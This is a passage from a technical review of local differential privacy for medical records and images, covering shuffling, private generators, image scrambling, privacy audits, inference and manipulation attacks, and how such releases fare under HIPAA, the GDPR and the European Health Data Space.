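| Local noise only | 26.9% | 96 |
| Local noise and shuffling | 0.35% | 6 |
| Central noise on the true count | None | 1.4 |

If the intermediary keeps a list of who sent what and shares it, only the local guarantee of ε = 5.65 remains, and an attacker guessing between "yes" and "no" can be right 99.65% of the time. A hospital can do the mixing itself by releasing perturbed rows in random order without patient numbers.

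Shuffling does little to protect a record with many fields. Among 10,000 patients, a local ε of 9.2 flips only one yes/no answer on average, which is too few to hide anyone. Perturbed medical tables often have a record-level ε in the thousands, and each row keeps enough detail for someone who knows the patient to recognise it even after shuffling.

### Artificial patients from a private generator

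A hospital can also train a generator on its true records with central differential privacy, whereas LDP-GAN learned only from perturbed records. The hospital can then release artificial patients, which developers can reuse freely. This is also one of the main advantages of releasing perturbed records.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that the Fréchet inception distance for artificial heart MRI scans rose from 15.4 without privacy to 26.8 at ε = 10 and 29.8 at ε = 1. This distance compares the features an image network finds in real and artificial images, and lower is better. For artificial health records in another study, the AUC fell from 80% to 68% at ε = 10 and 66% at ε = 1. Raising ε from 1 to 10 improved the AUC by only two points, so a larger ε alone would probably not recover the loss.

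For some generators, a method called private aggregation of teacher ensembles did better than DP-SGD at small ε. The hospital divides its patients into separate groups and trains a "teacher" network on each. The teachers vote on the label of a new example, and the hospital adds Laplace noise to the vote counts before releasing the label with the highest count. A "student" network learns only from these labels. If each patient is in only one group, changing that patient's record can change only one teacher's vote. The method needs enough patients to train many teachers, which a hospital with a few thousand records may not have.

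### Scrambled images

Image scrambling, or disguising, turns a scan into something people cannot recognise but a neural network can still learn from. The hospital scrambles its images with a secret key and sends them to a cloud company for training. *Secure-by-Disguise* (Rojas, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on four public medical datasets. The best one cuts each image into small blocks and multiplies the values in each block by a secret matrix. Each block position has its own matrix, which is the same for all images.

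Scrambling with this method lowered the F1 score for classifying breast tissue images by about 10%. The original scores were between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on the network. Scrambling lowered performance much more when the network had to outline polyps or wounds. The Dice score fell from 0.92 to 0.48 for polyps in colonoscopy images, and from 0.87 to between 0.68 and 0.69 for wounds.

The method has no differential privacy proof, so its protection depends on the key and on attacks failing. The tests also did not cover a weakness in its formula. The secret matrices are orthogonal, so they leave the sum of the squared values in a block unchanged. Anyone can calculate that sum for each scrambled block without the key and so find how bright the original block was. With blocks of four by four pixels, this turns a scrambled 256-by-256 image into a 64-by-64 picture of the original, unless the hospital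 has also rearranged the blocks or added enough noise.

Rojas and colleagues tested an attacker who has some original images together with their scrambled versions and uses them to estimate the matrices. With up to 100 such pairs, a classifier did no better than guessing on the images the attacker reconstructed, and it did worse as the number of pairs grew. This is surprising for the version without noise, because a block of two by two pixels in a colour image has only 12 values, so a dozen sufficiently different pairs should be enough to calculate its matrix exactly. The attack may have failed because of how the researchers ran it, so its failure is weak evidence that the images are safe.

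For classification, the hospital also sends the labels unaltered, so the cloud company learns each image's diagnosis. The trained network works only on images scrambled with the same key. Scrambling may therefore suit a hospital that rents computers to train its own network, but not one that wants to give data to developers who will use their networks elsewhere.

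## What a perturbed record can still reveal, and its legal status

A hospital that perturbs records can publish its mechanism and its ε without weakening the privacy guarantee, whereas a scrambled image is safe only while the key stays secret. But the guarantee covers only part of what a release can reveal about a patient, and meeting it does not by itself make the release legal.

### Facts that ε does not protect

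The guarantee limits what a patient's own record reveals, but not what a release reveals about people like them. If a release shows a link between smoking and lung cancer, that link affects what others believe about a smoker whether or not the smoker's record was included, as with the insurance premium in the first section.

No useful release can prevent this kind of inference. *Differential Privacy with Bounded Priors* (Tramèr, Huang and colleagues, 2015) cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that reasonably useful data cannot be protected against attackers with arbitrary prior beliefs.

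Local differential privacy also does not protect the rule for choosing patients. If a hospital announces that its release covers everyone who attended its HIV clinic, anyone who knows that a person is in the release learns that the person attended the clinic, however much noise is added to the record.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Inference Attack Models for Deep Learning on Medical Data*, tested an attacker who knows everything about a heart patient except one attribute, such as smoking, and infers it from a trained network's prediction. Flipping some of the predictions at random made the attack less accurate. The attack relies on the links between attributes and disease, so it should also work to some extent on patients outside the training data. Its success therefore needs to be compared with what the attacker could guess without the patient's record.

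Large values of ε sometimes protect better in practice than the bound suggests. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, point out that the central guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset, even against an attacker who knows every record but one. Real attackers usually know less, and their uncertainty about the other patients helps to hide the one they are after. This helps much less with a local release, because each row depends on only one patient, so an attacker who knows which row is the patient's gains nothing from knowing the others. The patient's remaining protection comes from the attacker not knowing the patient's medical history or which row is theirs.

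### Matching a known patient to a row

An attacker can sometimes tell whose record is whose even after the names are removed and the rows are shuffled. According to *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem*, Narayanan and colleagues showed that an attacker with imprecise knowledge of a person could find that person's record even in data with some noise added.

A calculation shows how this depends on the number of variables. Suppose a hospital releases 10,000 rows of yes/no variables, each randomised at ε = 1, and the attacker knows all of one patient's true answers. For simplicity, suppose the variables are unrelated and half of all patients have a "yes" for each one.

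With 23 variables, the patient's row matches the true answers on about 17, but so do about 170 other rows, which leaves the attacker with a shortlist. With 100 variables, the patient's row has more matches than any other in about 78% of releases. Real variables are often rare or related to each other, so an attacker would need more of them, but many hospital records have hundreds.

### Auditing a mechanism

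An audit attacks a mechanism many times and calculates the smallest ε that could explain the attacker's success. In 2024, Arcolezi and Gambs, in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, audited eight mechanisms for categories, at stated values of ε from 0.25 to 10 and with 25 to 200 categories. The procedure was:

1. Perturb category 1 a million times and category 2 a million times.
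2. Have an attack guess the true category from each output.
3. Count how often the attack guesses "category 1" when that is true, and how often when the truth is category 2.
4. Lower the first rate and raise the second slightly to allow for chance, then take the logarithm of their ratio.

The result is a lower limit on the real ε, with 99% confidence. A million trials can detect an ε of up to about 12.

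At a stated ε of 2, only randomised response had a measured ε close to 2. Several other mechanisms had a measured ε of at least 1, and binary local hashing, which sorts the categories into two random groups, had one of about 0.5. The gap between stated and measured ε grew with the number of categories, up to a factor of five. Arcolezi and Gambs suggest that either the attacks used to measure ε fall short of the worst case or the theoretical limits are too pessimistic.

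For at least two of the mechanisms, the attacks themselves limit the ε that the audit can measure. With binary local hashing, the audit's attack guesses at random among all the categories in the reported group. That group contains category 1 with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) if the true category is 1, and with probability of about one half if the true category is 2. The ratio of these probabilities never exceeds 2, so the audit cannot measure an ε above ln 2, or about 0.69, with this attack.

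A better attack guesses "category 1" only when the reported group contains category 1 and not category 2. This guess is right e^ε times as often as it is wrong, so the attack reaches the full stated privacy loss. The same is true of optimised unary encoding. At ε = 2, a row with a 1 in the first position and a 0 in the second appears 44% of the time when the true category is 1 and 6% of the time when it is 2, a ratio of e².

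A low audit result is therefore no reason to choose a larger ε. But a result above the stated ε proves that something is wrong, and Arcolezi and Gambs used such an audit to find a bug in a widely used Python package. The same test would have caught the error in LATENT, whose stated ε was 0.5 although the privacy loss from a single bit was 1.95.

Audits can miss faults. Arcolezi and Gambs also audited the method that hides one perturbed value among fake ones. The extra privacy claimed for this method does not hold for whole records, as the section on patient records explained. With 23 yes/no variables and a claimed ε of 1, the true ε is 3.7. The audit's attack looks at one variable at a time, and for these records it could measure an ε of no more than about 0.08. The most revealing row, which matches the patient in all 23 variables, appears only about once in four million releases.

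### Membership inference by a dishonest server

*Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how well an attacker can tell whether a person's data was used in training. Its first attack resembles the earlier one on noisy embeddings, in which a dishonest server plants a neuron that responds to one target.

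Here the neuron switches on only if a perturbed record lies within a set distance of the target's true record. The attack fails if the noise moves the target's record beyond that distance or moves someone else's within it.

If P is the probability that noise carries a record out of its own neighbourhood, n the number of records and k the number of possible outputs, the attacker's advantage is at least

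1 − P(n + k − 1)/(k − 1).

The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. For k-category randomised response, P is (k − 1)/(e^ε + k − 1), and the formula becomes

(e^ε − n)/(e^ε + k − 1).

With one record and a yes/no answer, this advantage equals the highest that ε allows, so no attack can do better. With ten records and 1,000 categories, the formula gives no guarantee at ε = 2, but it guarantees that the attacker is right 56% of the time at ε = 5 and 87% of the time at ε = 8.

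The attack did much better than these guarantees in experiments on everyday photographs. Its success rate was close to 100% as ε approached 6. With BitRand, keeping that rate below 80% on one image collection lowered the network's accuracy by at least 20%.

A second attack, on a vision transformer, came close to 100% at ε = 3. A mechanism with ε = 3 for the whole image would limit any attacker to 95%. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and the researchers added noise to each patch's embedding. If ε = 3 applies to each patch, the total for an image of 49 patches is 147. BitRand's formula also allows more leakage than its stated ε, as an earlier section showed.

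In a one-off release of records, the recipient already has the perturbed rows and can measure their distance from the target's record without tampering with a network.

### Reconstructing an image from typical images

An attacker can also use knowledge of what medical images usually look like. Wu and colleagues considered two hospitals that split a network. The first runs the early layers and sends their output to the second. An attacker who can run other mammograms through the early layers trains another network to turn the outputs back into images.

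When the hospitals split the network after its second convolution layer, the reconstructions of mammograms from two public datasets scored 0.999 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. When they split it after the sixth layer, the scores were 0.984 and 0.990, and details inside the breast remained clear. The outputs had no added noise, so these scores do not measure how well local differential privacy resists the attack.

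The same approach works on noisy data, because the attacker knows the mechanism and can train on public images with the same kind of noise added. For example, suppose every chest X-ray is approximately a mixture of 100 known patterns, which the attacker has learned from public X-rays. Fitting those patterns to a noisy image of 65,536 pixels divides the typical noise on each pixel by about 26.

The noisiest setting in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues adds Laplace noise of scale 4 to each pixel. Fitting reduces the error there from 5.7 times the brightness range to 0.22 times. At scale 1, it reduces the error from 1.4 times the range to 0.06 times, which would leave a clear picture. With enough Laplace noise for a whole-image ε of 1, the error after the same fitting would still be about 3,600 times the brightness range.

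Reconstructing a record doesn't violate the privacy guarantee, because reconstruction is post-processing. At a small ε, the attacker's network would produce a plausible X-ray almost unrelated to the patient's real one, but at the values of ε used in the published image studies, it could recover much of the real X-ray.

### The claim that local noise proved insufficient

In their review of medical studies, Mohammadi and colleagues write that local differential privacy proved insufficient in practice against sophisticated attacks. They cite three studies for this claim but give no ε alongside it.

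- The first clusters data from health sensors at several sites. The review's results table lists it at ε = 10, and its table of attacks describes the method as adding noise to outputs, not to records.
- The second is LDP-GAN, by 권 (Gwon), where one attack began to work at a stated ε of 0.75. If that ε covers one variable, as the results imply, the total for a record of 493 variables is about 370.
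- The third is the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, which is not about local noise. It deals with statistics that a trusted party publishes from genome-wide studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that differential privacy often adds more noise than necessary. For an attacker who starts at even odds, an ε of ln 3 is enough to keep their certainty at or below 75%. The ordinary definition would require an ε of ln 2 for the same protection, because it also covers attackers who start out much more or less certain. In the genome studies, the weaker requirement reduced the number of patients needed by up to 2,500.

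The review's claim is reasonable for large values of ε, where the privacy guarantee is very weak. The three studies do not show that local noise fails at a small record-level ε. If an attack exceeded the theoretical limit at a small ε, the mechanism or its code would have to be faulty.

### False reports

Local noise also makes it easier to corrupt a dataset. In randomised response, the recipient corrects for the noise by dividing by p − q, the difference between the chances of a true and a false "yes". This enlarges the influence of every report, including false ones. The table shows how an estimated disease rate changes when an attacker switches 100 of 10,000 reports from "no" to "yes".

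| ε | Change in the estimated share with the disease |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| No noise | 1.0 |

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that every one-round local method is vulnerable to participants who ignore the procedure and send made-up reports. The damage grows with the number of categories. An attacker who controls m of n reports about d categories can distort the estimated shares by roughly m√d/(εn), compared with m/n if they only lie about their own data and then follow the procedure. Ignoring constant factors, an attacker who controls 3% of the reports can make the estimate useless for 1,000 diagnosis codes at ε = 1.

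These attacks are hard to detect because an honest patient with any record could have produced any report, so no single report can be proven false. Cheu and colleagues also showed that the recipient cannot tell some manipulated datasets from honest reports about a different population.

The risk of false reports depends on who adds the noise. If a phone app adds it, anyone who can alter the app or open fake accounts can send false reports. If a hospital adds it to archived records, an attacker would have to get into the hospital's systems or control one of several hospitals that contribute records.

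Network training is also vulnerable to manipulation. With five grades of retinal disease and ε = 1, the corrected loss makes a false label count nearly four times as much as it would without noise. Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that devices run the correct software, or using cryptographic methods and shuffling, which resist manipulation much better.

### United States: the two HIPAA routes

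The HIPAA Privacy Rule lets a hospital share health records without patients' authorisation if it has de-identified them in one of two ways.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes the 18 types of identifier and must not know of any way the remaining information could identify someone. The rule does not require noise, so a record with an exact diagnosis and exact blood tests can qualify. A noisy date of birth may disqualify a record, because the list covers all parts of a date except the year, and guidance from the US health department says that a record containing parts or derivatives of a listed identifier does not qualify. Full-face photographs are also on the list, and it is unclear whether adding noise to one is enough to exempt it.

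Under expert determination, a qualified statistician must find that the risk is "very small" that an expected recipient could use the data, alone or with other reasonably available information, to identify someone. The statistician must also document the methods and results. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

An expert could use ε as part of the argument. Suppose each of 10,000 patients has one row and the hospital shuffles the rows. Exchanging two patients alters two rows, so the release can change the odds between any two candidate rows by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If the attacker starts with no idea which row belongs to a patient, the highest possible chance of picking the right one is

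e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 9,999).

This is 0.07% at a record-level ε of 1, 0.5% at ε = 2, 3.9% at ε = 3 and 69% at ε = 5. An expert could reasonably call 0.07% very small, but 69% gives no such assurance, so the expert would have to argue from what the recipient is likely to know.

### European Union: identifiability and the Health Data Space

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. Replacing names with codes is usually not enough, because someone holds the key that links the codes to the names.

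In September 2025, the Court of Justice clarified this test in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such data may be personal for the Board, which holds the key, without being personal for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify the people who commented. But the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depends on the Board's position when it collects the data.

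Perturbed records could therefore be anonymous for a company that receives them and still be personal data for the hospital. The hospital needs a legal basis for creating the release and must tell patients about likely recipients. If the company passes the data to someone who knows the patients well, such as an insurer with its own claims records, the rows may no longer be anonymous.

In 2014, EU data protection authorities adopted an opinion that lists three risks to check: singling out a person, linking records about the same person, and inferring facts about them. A small record-level ε limits all three, but the usual published settings do not, as the match on 100 variables showed.

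The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, sets separate rules for reusing health records for research and other secondary purposes. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. Public bodies will issue permits for purposes that include research and training algorithms. They will provide anonymised data where that is enough, and otherwise data with names replaced by codes. Users will work inside a secure processing environment, may take out only non-personal data, and may not try to identify anyone. The regulation also forbids some uses, such as insurance decisions that harm people.

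Like other secure environments, this arrangement weakens the case for local noise. A perturbed dataset could leave the environment only if it counted as non-personal.

None of these laws sets an ε that makes a release lawful. A small ε can support the claim that a recipient cannot identify anyone, but it does not replace a legal basis, notice to patients, a permit or a contract.

### What NIST asks organisations to state

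The NIST guidelines by Near and colleagues (SP 800-226) are voluntary. They treat ε and the unit of privacy as the two main parts of any guarantee. The unit is what may differ between the two datasets in the definition of differential privacy, such as one event or all of one person's data. The image studies, which give ε per pixel, show why a hospital should state both.

The guidelines also cover who holds the true data, whether the mechanism suits the task, whether the code is correct and how well the organisation protects the original records. Code can fail even when the mathematics is right. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so ordinary software for Laplace noise may produce some outputs from one true value and never from another. Such an output rules out the other value, whatever the stated ε.

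A useful statement about a perturbed archive would give the total ε and δ for everything released about one patient, including diagnoses, repeat visits and the pattern of missing tests. It would also name the mechanism, the software and the source of each variable's range, and say whether any field was released without noise.
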